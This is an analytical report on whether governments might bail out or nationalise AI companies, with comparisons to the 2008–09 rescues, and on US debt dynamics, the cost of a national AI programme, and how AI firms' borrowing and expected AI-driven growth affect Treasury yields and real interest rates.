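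The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers an outright US government takeover of AI laboratories unlikely, but expects the government to gain more say over releases, security and access. It names four events that could push Washington further: a model with dangerous new abilities, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough. It does not list bankruptcy, but if the armed forces depended on a laboratory that was about to close, the government would have an urgent reason to keep it running.

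A financial collapse would also make a takeover easier and weaken Belfield's objections about cost and lawsuits. If a company's shares had lost most of their value, the price would be far lower, and its owners might welcome the offer.

President Trump suggested in November that the government take a stake in Nvidia. This would not be a rescue, because Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in its latest reported quarter and does not need public money. The stake would matter more as a precedent, since a government that owned part of Nvidia would have a financial reason to protect the company's customers from bankruptcy.

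Some conservatives and some Democrats oppose a bailout. The conservative podcast host Daniel Horowitz warns that Republicans are reviving "too big to fail" in the name of beating China, and he wants lenders and investors to absorb any losses. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has pressed the White House and OpenAI about the possibility that taxpayers will pay for AI companies' bad bets.

A financial panic might end such opposition. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion bank rescue by 228 votes to 205. Share prices plunged, and Congress passed an amended version four days later. The Chinese government could act without a vote by telling its state-owned banks to extend a struggling company's loans.

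### What the rescues of 2008–09 protected

The American rescues of 2008–09 treated owners and lenders very differently:

| Rescue | Size | Who was protected | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, an insurer | Up to $182 billion committed | Trading partners, who received full payment | Gain of about $23 billion |
| General Motors, Chrysler and their finance arms | About $80 billion | Factories, workers and suppliers; most shareholders and many lenders lost heavily | Loss of roughly $10 billion |
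| Guarantee of new bank debt | Up to $346 billion outstanding | Buyers of the new debt | $10.4 billion in fees, about $0.2 billion in losses |

The bank guarantee is the most encouraging precedent for AI, since it cost almost nothing and the government charged for it. But it worked because the banks' main problem was a panic, and most could pay their debts once lenders trusted them again. A guarantee can't make a data centre company solvent if its revenue never covers its costs.

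In 2008, the government could also hold AIG's mortgage investments until their prices recovered. Chips that a government took over in 2027 would be outdated a few years later, so it would have to use them at once or accept the loss.

Banks also had a stronger claim to rescue because depositors and short-term lenders could withdraw their money within days, and the failure of one bank could stop payments across the economy. CoreWeave's bondholders cannot demand repayment before the bonds mature. The automobile rescue resembles an AI rescue more closely in this respect, but carmakers supported hundreds of thousands of jobs, while a finished data centre employs few people.

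Officials would also have less freedom than in 2008. Congress has since limited the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to broad programmes for solvent borrowers, so the Fed could not lend to one failing company as it did to AIG. The Pentagon's lending office might help a supplier it considered important to defence, but a rescue of hundreds of billions of dollars would almost certainly need a new law. Santander's *International Monetary Fund* (2026) reports the IMF's view that high debt and inflation leave governments less able to respond to a crisis than they were for much of the past two decades.

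### A laboratory, its lenders or its data centres

A government worried about a rival would want to keep the country's computing power, researchers and models. It could often do so without rescuing the company that has them.

Data centres remain usable after their owner goes bankrupt, and an American court can let the company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts or sells its assets. If Amazon bought CoreWeave's equipment at half price, the country would have as many chips as before, and Amazon would have less debt to service on them than CoreWeave had. Half-built sites are harder to save, since they earn nothing and may lack power. If no private buyer came forward, the government could guarantee new loans to finish them or promise to buy some of their computing capacity.

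Rescuing **lenders** would do the least to help the country compete in AI. If the government guaranteed CoreWeave's existing 2031 bonds, their price would rise from 74 cents to about $1.20 per dollar of face value, because they pay 9.75 per cent and would then be almost as safe as Treasuries. Bondholders would gain about 46 cents, but the guarantee would not add to the country's supply of chips. The government might still act if lenders' losses threatened the wider financial system. Fortune (2026) reports that funds which lend directly to companies, a market worth more than $1 trillion, have about 15 per cent of their portfolios in AI and information technology. Pension funds and insurers also hold AI debt.

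**Laboratories** are the most fragile of the three, because much of their value lies in staff who can leave. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. A government that wanted to keep such a team together would have to act before salaries stopped, by lending to the laboratory or paying in advance to use its models. It could also let a stronger American company buy the laboratory. That would cost taxpayers nothing, but it would leave fewer competitors.

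In December 2026 the hyperscalers could still afford to buy most of a failing AI company's assets. If they ran short of credit too, pressure for a public rescue would grow much stronger, because the state might be the only large buyer left.

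## How interest rates limit what a government can borrow

A government that rescued its AI companies or started a national AI project would probably borrow most of the money, adding to its existing debt. How much it can borrow depends on whether its debt grows faster than the economy that funds the interest payments.

### The debt equation

Suppose a government owes D₀ at the start of a year and pays an average interest rate of r. Over the year, interest adds to the debt, and a positive primary balance B (revenue minus spending, with interest left out) reduces it:

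D₁ = (1 + r)D₀ − B

Economists compare debt with GDP because a larger economy can pay more tax. If GDP grows at the rate g, dividing both sides by the new GDP gives

d₁ = d₀ × (1 + r)/(1 + g) − b

where d is the debt and b the primary balance, both as shares of GDP. Both r and g include inflation. The debt ratio holds steady when d₁ equals d₀, which requires a primary balance of

b = d × (r − g)/(1 + g)

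Take a country whose debt equals its GDP and whose economy grows by 4 per cent a year. If it pays 5 per cent interest, it needs a primary surplus of almost 1 per cent of GDP to stop its ratio of debt to GDP rising. If it pays 3 per cent, it can run a primary deficit of almost 1 per cent of GDP every year without the ratio rising. With half as much debt, the surplus and the deficit would both be half as large, so higher interest rates do more harm to a government that already owes a lot.

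### The American position

In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, the US government collected $5.4 trillion and spent $7.4 trillion. The deficit was $1.99 trillion, and net interest was $1.05 trillion, or 3.2 per cent of GDP, according to Collection Industry News' *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, puts the deficit at 6.2 per cent of GDP, compared with an average of 3.8 per cent over 50 years (Pringle (2026), *After a summer of reorganizing public debt*). The economist Justin Wolfers divides the deficit into interest and the primary deficit, each about 3 per cent of GDP (Wolfers (2026), *Can America Grow Its Way Out of Debt?*).

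Some of the deficit was temporary. KSL reports that the government refunded about $145 billion of tariffs after the Supreme Court found some of them unlawful. Corporate tax revenue also fell by $43 billion, or 9 per cent, although many companies' profits rose. One reason was that the 2025 tax law allowed faster write-offs, so the AI boom is probably already adding a little to federal borrowing.

The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Current Federal Debt and Deficit* lists debt held by the public at $32.6 trillion, or about 100 per cent of GDP. The more common figure of $40 trillion also includes what the Treasury owes to the government's own trust funds. Gross interest of $1.36 trillion is higher than net interest partly because it includes interest on that trust fund debt.

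The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose by more than a percentage point after the war with Iran began, and reached 5.23 per cent on 25 September, according to Ma (2026), in *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get*. In October KSL reported that it had recently been at its highest since 2002. Oil prices and heavy borrowing by AI companies were among the causes. Yields have eased since, but on 3 December they were still high at every maturity, as listed by More (2026), in *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*:

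| Time until repayment | Yield |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.34% |
| 1 year | 4.70% |
| 2 years | 4.85% |
| 10 years | 5.06% |
| 30 years | 5.40% |

The next day, an unexpected fall in employment brought the ten-year yield down to 5.01 per cent (RTTNews' *Treasuries Move Notably Higher Following Soft Jobs Data* (2026)).

### Old debt and new debt

The government pays much less than 5 per cent on most of what it owes, because it sold many of its bonds when yields were lower. The average rate on the whole debt was 3.53 per cent at the end of September, only 0.17 percentage points higher than a year earlier, even though yields on new bonds had risen much more.

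It matters a great deal which rate goes into the equation as r. The choice of g matters too, because the economy was growing by about 6 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, and few forecasters expect that to last. CBO expects real growth of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 (CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026)). Bond prices imply inflation of about 2.1 per cent over the next decade, so a reasonable forecast of g is about 4 per cent. With debt at 100 per cent of GDP and a primary deficit of 2.9 per cent, the equation gives:

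| Interest rate and growth | Primary balance that holds the ratio steady | Change in the ratio in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.53% and 6% (average rate, recent growth) | −2.3% of GDP | +0.6 points |
| 3.53% and 4% (average rate, forecast growth) | −0.5% | +2.4 points |
| 5% and 4% (rate on new bonds, forecast growth) | +1.0% | +3.9 points |

The first row is close to what has happened recently. Debt was 99 per cent of GDP at the end of fiscal 2025, according to Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook*, and about 100 per cent a year later. The third row shows where the country would be heading if yields stayed at 5 per cent until the Treasury had refinanced all its old debt. The debt seems fairly harmless if one looks only at the average rate, and already a problem if one looks only at the rate on new bonds.

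How soon the average interest rate on the debt catches up with current rates depends on how much debt falls due. About a third of the debt, more than $10 trillion, matures within twelve months. If the Treasury had to pay one percentage point more on $10 trillion, its interest bill would rise by $100 billion a year. The actual increase may be smaller, because much of the maturing debt is in Treasury bills, which last a year or less and already pay fairly close to current rates.

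In February CBO expected the average interest rate on federal debt to reach 3.9 per cent in the last years of its ten-year forecast, and nominal GDP to grow by 3.8 or 3.9 per cent in 2026 and 2027 (Fortune (2026)). Brookings calculated from the same forecast that the average rate would exceed growth by 2031. CBO had assumed that ten-year bonds would yield 4.1 per cent in 2026 and 4.4 per cent in the 2030s. If yields stay at 5 per cent, the average rate will overtake growth sooner, unless inflation keeps nominal growth high.

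Over the summer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the Treasury more exposed to changes in interest rates by buying back long bonds and selling short-term debt instead. Replacing $100 billion of thirty-year bonds at 5.4 per cent with three-month bills at 4.34 per cent saves about $1.1 billion a year at first, but the Treasury has to find new lenders every three months. Pringle quotes JPMorgan's James Sullivan, who compared the policy to "paying your mortgage with your credit card". In early December, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise short-term rates by a quarter of a percentage point the following week, which would reduce the saving.

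### What higher rates would cost

On 8 October CBO estimated that deficits would be nearly $2 trillion higher in total if interest rates stayed half a point above its February forecast until 2036, and $6 trillion higher if they stayed 1.5 points above it, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026). The Committee, which campaigns for smaller deficits, had earlier used CBO's online tool to estimate that a one-point rise would add $3.5 trillion to the debt (*1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt*, 2026).

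| Rates compared with the forecast | Average ten-year yield | Added to deficits through 2036 | Debt in 2036, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 4.3% | – | 120% |
| 0.5 points higher | 4.8% | $1.9 trillion | 124% |
| 1 point higher (Committee's estimate) | 5.3% | $3.5 trillion | 128% |
| 1.5 points higher | 5.8% | $6 trillion | 133% |

EconoTimes' *Congressional Budget Office Puts Higher-Rate Deficit Cost at $6 Trillion* (2026) reports that $4.9 trillion of the $6 trillion is extra interest on debt already in the forecast. The other $1.1 trillion is interest on what the government would have to borrow to pay that extra interest.

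Yields in early December were closest to the one-point scenario. Ten-year bonds yielded about 0.9 points more than CBO had forecast for 2026, and three-month bills about one point more. But CBO's estimates assume that the rest of the economy is unchanged. If yields are high because the economy is growing quickly, tax revenue will offset some of the cost, but nothing will offset it if yields are high because lenders are worried about the debt.

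### A programme of 1 per cent of GDP

Suppose the United States spent 1 per cent of GDP a year, about $330 billion, on a national AI project for five years and borrowed all of it. To keep the example simple, GDP stays at $33 trillion, the Treasury borrows at the end of each year, and it borrows to pay the interest as well. At 5 per cent, the debt grows like this:

1. After the first year the programme's debt is $330 billion.
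2. After the second it is $330 billion × 1.05 + $330 billion, or about $677 billion.
3. After the third it is $1.04 trillion, and after the fourth $1.42 trillion.
4. After the fifth it is $1.82 trillion, of which $1.65 trillion paid for AI and the rest for interest.

From then on, the interest is about $90 billion a year, and it continues after the chips have worn out. At 3 per cent, the debt would reach $1.75 trillion and the interest would be about $50 billion a year. At 2 per cent, slightly more than China's government paid on ten-year bonds in 2025, the interest would be $34 billion. A rise in yields from 3 to 5 per cent adds about $40 billion to the programme's annual cost, or 0.12 per cent of GDP. That is a lot of money, but it would hardly deter a government that thought its security was at stake.

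The extra borrowing would also raise the interest rate the Treasury pays on the rest of its debt. In its long-run forecasts, CBO assumes that each additional percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises interest rates by 2 basis points (Schafer 2024, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Debt and Long-Term Interest Rates*). The programme's $1.82 trillion equals 5.5 per cent of GDP, so it would raise rates by about 11 basis points. Once the Treasury had refinanced its other $32.6 trillion of debt at the higher rate, it would pay about $36 billion more a year in interest.

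This effect is hard to measure. Governments borrow most in recessions, when the Federal Reserve is cutting rates, so a simple comparison can make debt appear to lower interest rates. The Dallas Fed tried to separate the effect of debt from that of recessions and found that rates rise 3 basis points per point of debt. *The Causal Effect of Debt on Interest Rates* (Bhatt, Diercks and colleagues, 2026) uses a natural experiment in which investors came to expect a stimulus paid for with borrowed money. It finds that each point of expected debt adds 1 to 2 basis points to the neutral rate, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, and another 2 to 3 basis points to the term premium on ten-year bonds. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, gave a lower figure of 1.5 basis points in October, according to UA.News' *CBO chief estimates US needs 5–6% real GDP growth to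 stabilize debt*.

| Rise in rates per point of debt | Rise caused by the programme | Extra interest on other debt | Total with the programme's own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 basis points (Swagel) | 8 basis points | $27 billion a year | $118 billion |
| 2 (CBO's long-run forecasts) | 11 | $36 billion | $127 billion |
| 3 (Dallas Fed) | 17 | $54 billion | $145 billion |
| 3 to 5 (Bhatt and colleagues) | 17 to 28 | $54–90 billion | $145–181 billion |

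The highest figure is probably too high for the whole debt, because the term premium applies to long bonds and the Treasury has been moving towards short ones.

The table also gives a way to calculate what an extra dollar of borrowing costs. If interest rates rise by s percentage points for each percentage point of debt to GDP, and debt is d times GDP, every new dollar adds s × d dollars a year to the interest on existing debt. With CBO's figure of 0.02 and debt at about 100 per cent of GDP, that is 2 cents. A dollar borrowed at 5 per cent therefore costs the Treasury about 7 cents a year. If debt were 50 per cent of GDP, it would cost 6 cents.

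The effect on other debt looks even more important if the aim is to keep the debt ratio steady. With growth at 4 per cent and interest at 5, the steady-balance formula implies that Congress must find only about $17 billion a year in taxes or spending cuts to stop the programme's own debt growing relative to GDP. Because the economy is growing too, the Treasury can borrow the rest of the $90 billion. But the 11-basis-point rise on the other $32.6 trillion adds about $35 billion a year to what Congress must find, twice as much as the programme's own debt requires. By this measure, the main fiscal cost of a large AI programme would be higher interest on the debt the country already has.

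Investors respond to expected debt, so interest rates could start to rise when Congress passed the programme, years before most of the money was spent. For comparison, CBO estimates that the 2025 tax law will add $4.7 trillion to deficits through 2035 and raise interest rates by 10 to 20 basis points in most years, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

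A general rise in yields would cost far more than all of these. A rise of one percentage point costs $326 billion a year once it has spread to the whole debt, about as much as a year of the AI programme. The Committee's $3.5 trillion estimate for such a rise is about twice what the programme would borrow in total.

### Why there is no fixed ceiling

It is tempting to look for a level of debt at which lenders stop lending. Turning the steady-balance formula around shows why nobody has found one. If b is the largest primary surplus that a country's politicians would keep up for many years, the most debt it can hold steady is

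d = b × (1 + g)/(r − g)

Suppose Congress would never run a primary surplus of more than 2 per cent of GDP, and the economy grows by 4 per cent a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the country could sustain debt of 208 per cent of GDP. At 6 per cent, the limit falls to 104 per cent, close to what the United States already owes. If the interest rate is below 4 per cent, the formula sets no limit.

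The limit therefore depends on the interest rate, which depends on whether lenders believe the government can pay. If they do, they accept 5 per cent, a rate at which it can pay. If enough of them start to doubt it, they ask for 6 per cent, which makes their doubts more reasonable. Nobody knows, either, what share of GDP a government would be willing to collect in taxes for its bondholders until it has to try. wallstreet-online's *200 Milliarden US-Dollar Zinsen im Monat* notes that CBO also cannot name a date for a crisis.

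Countries' experiences differ widely, as the formula suggests they should. Japan's public debt is more than twice its GDP, yet for years its government borrowed at interest rates close to zero. Britain owed less than half as much relative to its economy in September 2022, when its government announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year, a little under 2 per cent of GDP, without explaining how it would pay for them. Yields on thirty-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days. Pension funds that had invested with borrowed money made the fall in bond prices much worse, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds. The government soon dropped most of the tax cuts.

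An AI programme of 1 per cent of GDP would be smaller and end after five years, and the United States has a deeper market for its bonds. Britain's experience still suggests that lenders care about how a government presents its plans. A programme with a fixed length and an official cost estimate would probably worry them less than an open-ended promise to outspend a rival.

### How near is the limit?

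The Committee's president, Maya MacGuineas, thinks the danger is close. She argues that higher interest leads to more debt, which leads to higher interest, until "the whole thing could come crashing down". *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026) quotes her list of the past year's milestones, which include interest payments larger than the defence budget. Others say the spiral has begun, because the government pays about 5 per cent on new bonds while the economy will probably grow by only about 4 per cent a year in the medium term (Ma, 2026, *The U.S. economy is running hot and stuck on a hamster wheel*).

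CBO's long-term forecasts suggest that the present course cannot continue indefinitely. Even at the interest rates it expected in February, debt would reach 175 per cent of GDP by 2056. In a September letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, Swagel estimated that a one-percentage-point rise in rates would push debt to 222 per cent, not counting the further rise in rates that so much debt would cause. The annual deficit would then be 14 per cent of GDP, with interest making up almost all of the increase over the baseline.

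But these forecasts cover thirty years, and lenders in late 2026 did not behave as if a crisis were near. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Federal Debt Management* (2026) that the Treasury was meeting its borrowing needs but that the outlook posed risks. The Treasury held 444 auctions in fiscal 2025 and borrowed $1.9 trillion for government operations. In late November, buyers pushed long-term yields down even though they expected the Federal Reserve to raise short-term rates (Tiarsmith, *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*, 2026).

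A government can nearly always sell its bonds if it offers a high enough yield, so the prices lenders accept are more informative than whether an auction succeeds. On 3 December, ten-year bonds yielded only 0.21 percentage points more than two-year ones (Carew, *US yields close to flat as investors await November jobs report*). Lenders who expected a debt crisis within the decade would surely want a much higher yield for lending for eight more years. Bond prices also implied average inflation of about 2.1 per cent, so investors did not expect the government to reduce its debt by allowing high inflation.

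Investors also still treated Treasuries as a refuge. Brian Rehling of Wells Fargo told Carew that money moves into them when share prices fall. A government that had to rescue AI companies after a stock market crash might therefore see its borrowing costs fall just as it needed to borrow, unless investors were worried about the government's debt itself.

The Treasury has been borrowing far more than the AI programme requires. The deficit in October 2026 alone was $409 billion, more than a full year's spending on the programme, though it included some payments due in November. IBTimes UK's *US Debt Surges 105% in a Decade to $40.2T* (2026) reports that the whole 2026 deficit was $140 billion larger than CBO had forecast in February. Lenders financed the extra $140 billion, which was more than two-fifths of a year's spending on the programme.

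On this evidence, the United States could probably borrow $330 billion a year for AI from 2027 without its lenders refusing. The programme would add only about 5 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio, which CBO already expected to rise by about 20 points by 2036. The critics are right that debt cannot rise faster than GDP forever, and the risk would be greater if the programme came on top of a war, a recession or another large tax cut. Lenders can also change their minds faster than a data centre can be built. An early test will come in the second week of December, when the Treasury has to sell $119 billion of bonds in three days (*US-Staatsanleihen* (2026)).

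### Who else wants the money

Congress may refuse to fund an AI programme long before lenders stop lending to the government. The programme would compete with spending that many more voters support, and most of that spending grows without a new vote in Congress. According to the Committee, spending on Social Security and health care will rise from 11.2 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 12.5 per cent in 2036. This increase is permanent and larger than the cost of the whole AI programme.

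A five-year programme that began in 2027 would also be badly timed. It would end in 2031, so its full interest bill would arrive just as Congress had to find money for pensions. The Committee expects the trust fund for Social Security pensions to run out in 2032, after which the law requires benefit cuts averaging 28 per cent unless Congress acts. Federal interest payments will also take up more of the budget. CBO's February forecast had them rising from 3.2 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.6 per cent in 2036, and they reach nearly 6 per cent in the Committee's one-point scenario.

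Supporters of defence spending would be natural allies of an AI programme, since both are justified by the need to keep up with rival powers, but the two also compete for the same money. CBO estimates that the Golden Dome missile defence system could cost more than $1 trillion over 20 years. That would average about $50 billion a year, more than the Pentagon's whole multi-year request for AI infrastructure.

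Congress votes on most defence and research spending every year, while interest, pensions and health benefits mostly continue automatically. An AI budget of $330 billion a year would increase the spending that Congress votes on annually by about a fifth. This spending is the easiest to cut when interest costs rise, because lawmakers can approve less of it. CBO (2026) already expects it to shrink relative to GDP. As in Britain, higher yields can therefore limit AI spending by raising the cost of older debt.

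But high yields do not stop Congress from borrowing for things it wants. It passed the 2025 tax law when ten-year bonds yielded more than 4 per cent, and CBO estimates that the law will add nearly three times as much to deficits as the AI programme would spend. Reporter.gr's *Το δημοσιονομικό έλλειμμα των ΗΠΑ εκτινάσσεται σχεδόν στα $2 τρισ*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, notes that neither party made the deficit a priority before the November elections. President Trump had promised $5,000 cheques to adult citizens if Republicans kept control of Congress, at a cost of more than $1 trillion. Democrats campaigned on restoring cuts to health care.

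Voters receive tax cuts and cheques within months, but the benefits of a government data centre are distant and hard to see. An AI programme would probably need a visible threat from a rival, as Apollo did, before voters accepted borrowing for it as readily.

Opponents of the AI programme would have regular chances to stop it. The stopgap funding law expires on 11 December, and MacGuineas has urged Congress to add no new deficit spending when it renews the funding. Congress also limits the total debt by law, currently to $41.1 trillion, and the Treasury is likely to reach that limit in 2027. Congress has always eventually raised or suspended the limit, often after months of bargaining in which a minority could demand spending cuts. Federal debt is rising by about $2.5 trillion a year, so each year of the AI programme would add as much to the debt as seven weeks of ordinary borrowing.

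## How the AI boom affects government borrowing costs

A one-percentage-point rise in yields would cost the US government about as much each year as a national AI project. The AI boom could push yields up because companies that borrow to build data centres compete with the Treasury for lenders' money, and because people who expect AI to make them richer have less reason to save. Yet long-term yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models.

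### Competition for savings

Suppose pension funds, insurers and other savers want to lend $1 trillion this year at an interest rate of 5 per cent, and governments and companies want to borrow the same amount. If AI companies then want to borrow another $100 billion, the rate has to rise until savers lend more or somebody else borrows less. The complaint in 2026 was that AI companies' borrowing raised the rate governments pay, the reverse of the usual crowding out, in which government borrowing raises the rate companies pay.

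Neither the Treasury nor the AI companies borrow much less when rates rise. The Treasury has to raise whatever Congress has voted to spend. *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI companies "almost yield-agnostic" because they expect such high returns. Rates therefore have to rise further, until other borrowers, such as homebuyers and ordinary businesses, cut back.

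AI companies also like to borrow for a long time. When yields rise, the price of a thirty-year bond falls much more than the price of a two-year bond, and lenders want a term premium for carrying that risk. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a Dallas Fed article from February 2026, describe three ways in which AI companies add to the risk that investors must hold:

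- They sell long bonds. About $300 billion of AI bonds in 2026 would carry as much interest-rate risk as $360 billion of ten-year Treasuries, or about an eighth of the risk in all the bonds the Treasury sells.
- They take floating-rate loans from private lenders and then sign swaps, contracts under which they pay a fixed rate and receive a floating one. The risk passes to whoever takes the other side. In the last quarter of 2025, such swaps may have added the equivalent of $50 billion of ten-year bonds.
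- They may displace banks in the bond market. Banks usually swap their fixed-rate bonds into floating-rate debt, which takes risk off other investors' hands, so fewer bank bonds would leave those investors with more of it.

By June, Ramaswamy had raised the estimate from an eighth to roughly 15 per cent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026).

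Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* reports that American companies with good credit ratings sold about $1.36 trillion of bonds through July 2026, 27 per cent more than a year earlier. The market analyst Ed Yardeni gives a higher total, $1.7 trillion, but the same growth rate. *US-Staatsanleihen* reports that Fitch's count, which leaves out banks and other financial companies, reached $940 billion through October, up 33 per cent, or about $230 billion. By mid-November, Fitch's separate count of AI bonds was already about $170 billion above its total for all of 2025, so AI companies probably account for most of the growth.

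Yardeni thinks heavy corporate borrowing is crowding out government borrowing. So many corporate bonds would normally raise the premium companies pay over Treasury yields, but over the summer that premium barely moved and Treasury yields rose instead. Over twelve months, private foreign investors also put $390 billion into American corporate bonds and $329 billion into Treasury notes and bonds. But those investors might not have bought more Treasuries if there had been fewer corporate bonds. Foreign central banks were also losing interest in Treasuries in the same period, which nobody attributes to AI.

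Estimates of how government debt affects interest rates give a rough idea of the effect of AI borrowing. They range from 1.5 to 5 basis points for each percentage point of debt relative to GDP. The five largest AI borrowers had sold $370 billion of bonds by early November, about 1.1 per cent of US GDP, which would raise yields by 2 to 6 basis points. But investors also respond to expected borrowing, and De Vere and colleagues cite forecasts of $3 trillion to $5 trillion of data centre spending over three to five years. If bonds pay for 35 per cent of it, the share Goldman Sachs estimates for 2026, yields would rise by 5 to 27 basis points. The effect could be somewhat larger because AI companies sell longer-term bonds than the Treasury does on average.

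Asset managers, who all have a commercial interest in the question, disagree about how much AI borrowing affects yields. Lotfi Karoui of PIMCO, which manages bond funds, accepts that it could raise yields over several years but says that it explains little of the rise so far (Karoui, in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*). By late May the hyperscalers had issued more than 30 per cent of the year's thirty-year dollar corporate bonds but only 13 per cent of the ten-year ones. The premium on their longest bonds had risen, so some of the pressure was falling on the companies' own borrowing costs.

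MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) makes the related objection that a bond from a very safe company is a close substitute for a Treasury bond, but a riskier one is not. As the premium on AI companies' bonds rises, those bonds draw fewer buyers away from Treasuries, and borrowing becomes more expensive for the companies. MSCI, which sells indexes and risk models to investors, concedes that the amount of AI debt could still raise yields on everything. The market in late 2026 only partly fit the objection. Oracle's premium had jumped, but its four large competitors still borrowed almost as cheaply as before.

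Seamus Mac Gorain of JPMorgan Asset Management takes the opposite view to PIMCO. He expects ten-year Treasury yields to stay between 4.5 and 5.25 per cent until AI companies borrow less, which he does not expect before the end of 2027 (HeadTopics' *JPMorgan Analyst Predicts Bond Yields Stuck High Until AI Debt Surge Ends*). His firm also sells bond funds, and he recommends buying at those yields.

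### What else raised yields in 2026

The ten-year Treasury yield rose by 99 basis points in the year to 3 December. The direct effect of AI borrowing, at 5 to 27 basis points, would be a small part of that.

Oil and the Federal Reserve probably explain most of the rise in yields in the spring. The war with Iran began at the end of February and made oil more expensive, and investors began to expect higher short-term rates to fight inflation. Yields rose 51 basis points between 27 February and 27 May, and Karoui attributes 38 of those points to expected short-term rates and 13 to the term premium. If AI bonds had been the main cause, the term premium should have risen more.

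AI can also affect the 38 points that Karoui's calculation attributes to expected Fed policy. Data centre construction increases demand for workers, equipment and electricity before AI has made the economy much more productive. This helps keep inflation up and gives the Fed a reason to raise rates. Jonathan Hill of Barclays told Reuters (via BNN Bloomberg) that yields adjusted for inflation had risen while expected inflation had hardly changed. An investment boom would have that effect, but so would larger deficits or a stricter central bank.

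Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, blames the deficit. He points out in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026) that the effect on the supply of savings depends on each sector's net borrowing. American companies' net borrowing is far lower than it was in the technology boom around 2000, while government borrowing is very high for peacetime. The $1.99 trillion deficit was more than five times what the big AI companies raised in bonds.

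Comparing the increases in 2026 gives a different result. The deficit grew by about $210 billion from the year before, and AI companies' bond sales grew by at least $170 billion. Brooks would answer that lenders have become less tolerant of the same deficits. *America's Risky Debt* supports this view. In it, Lustig (2026) argues that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries, which fall in price on bad news about the budget.

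AI shares fell sharply in early November, and Brooks thought this was a "natural experiment". If the AI boom had been holding long-term yields up, those yields should have fallen too. Brooks's *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) finds essentially no effect. According to Ma's *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt* (2026), he also looked at the yield that bond prices imply for a ten-year bond bought ten years from now, which hardly depends on the state of the economy in the next year or two. That yield did not fall either.

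It was a poor experiment because the same week brought the midterm elections and a jobs report showing more than twice the expected employment growth. The jobs report alone would have raised yields. AI companies also kept borrowing heavily, so the supply of bonds that was supposedly holding yields up remained.

Three weeks earlier, yields had fallen after bad news about AI. On 15 October the ten-year yield fell 9 basis points and the thirty-year yield fell 10, even though two inflation reports were worse than expected (Yardeni (2026), *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). As the title suggests, investors may simply have feared slower growth, so this episode does not isolate the effect of AI borrowing either.

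AI bonds probably explain a modest part of the year's rise in yields. The boom's effect on growth and inflation may have raised them by as much, but nobody has separated it from the effects of oil prices and the deficit.

### Why expecting growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and some would like to borrow against their future income, so lenders can charge higher interest rates. A standard economic formula gives the size of this effect. Its r and g are both adjusted for inflation, unlike those in the debt equation, and its g is growth in consumption per person.

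1. Someone who consumes an amount C this year values one more dollar at 1/C^γ. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, a person who is 1 per cent richer values another dollar about 2 per cent less.
2. Lending a dollar for a year therefore costs the lender 1/C^γ today. The lender gets 1 + r dollars back, but by then consumes C(1 + g) and values each dollar at 1/[C(1 + g)]^γ.
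3. People are also impatient, so they divide anything they will receive next year by 1 + ρ.
4. If lending were worth more than it cost, people would lend more and the interest rate would fall. It settles where the two are equal: 1/C^γ = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ) × 1/[C(1 + g)]^γ.
5. C cancels out, which leaves 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ. For small numbers this is close to

r = ρ + γg

Suppose ρ is 1 per cent, γ is 2 and consumption grows by 1 per cent a year. The interest rate is then 3 per cent. If AI leads people to expect 3 per cent growth instead, the interest rate rises to 7 per cent, a four-point increase for a two-point increase in growth. Whenever γ is above 1, faster expected growth raises the interest rate by more than the increase in growth, which makes debt harder to sustain.

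Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first posted in January 2023. They argue that real interest rates should rise if people expect transformative AI, whether they think it will enrich them or kill them. If there is a chance p each year that everyone dies, lenders have less reason to save, and the formula becomes r = ρ + p + γg. A 1 per cent annual chance of extinction therefore adds one percentage point to the real rate. Low real rates would then be evidence that investors expect neither outcome soon.

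The argument that fear of catastrophe raises yields works only for extinction. A disaster that left survivors poorer would make a safe bond more valuable to them, so fear of such a disaster should lower yields. Uncertainty about growth also makes people save more as a precaution. Chow and colleagues found that countries with faster expected or actual growth have higher real interest rates over the medium term, but earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, found a weak or negative relationship.

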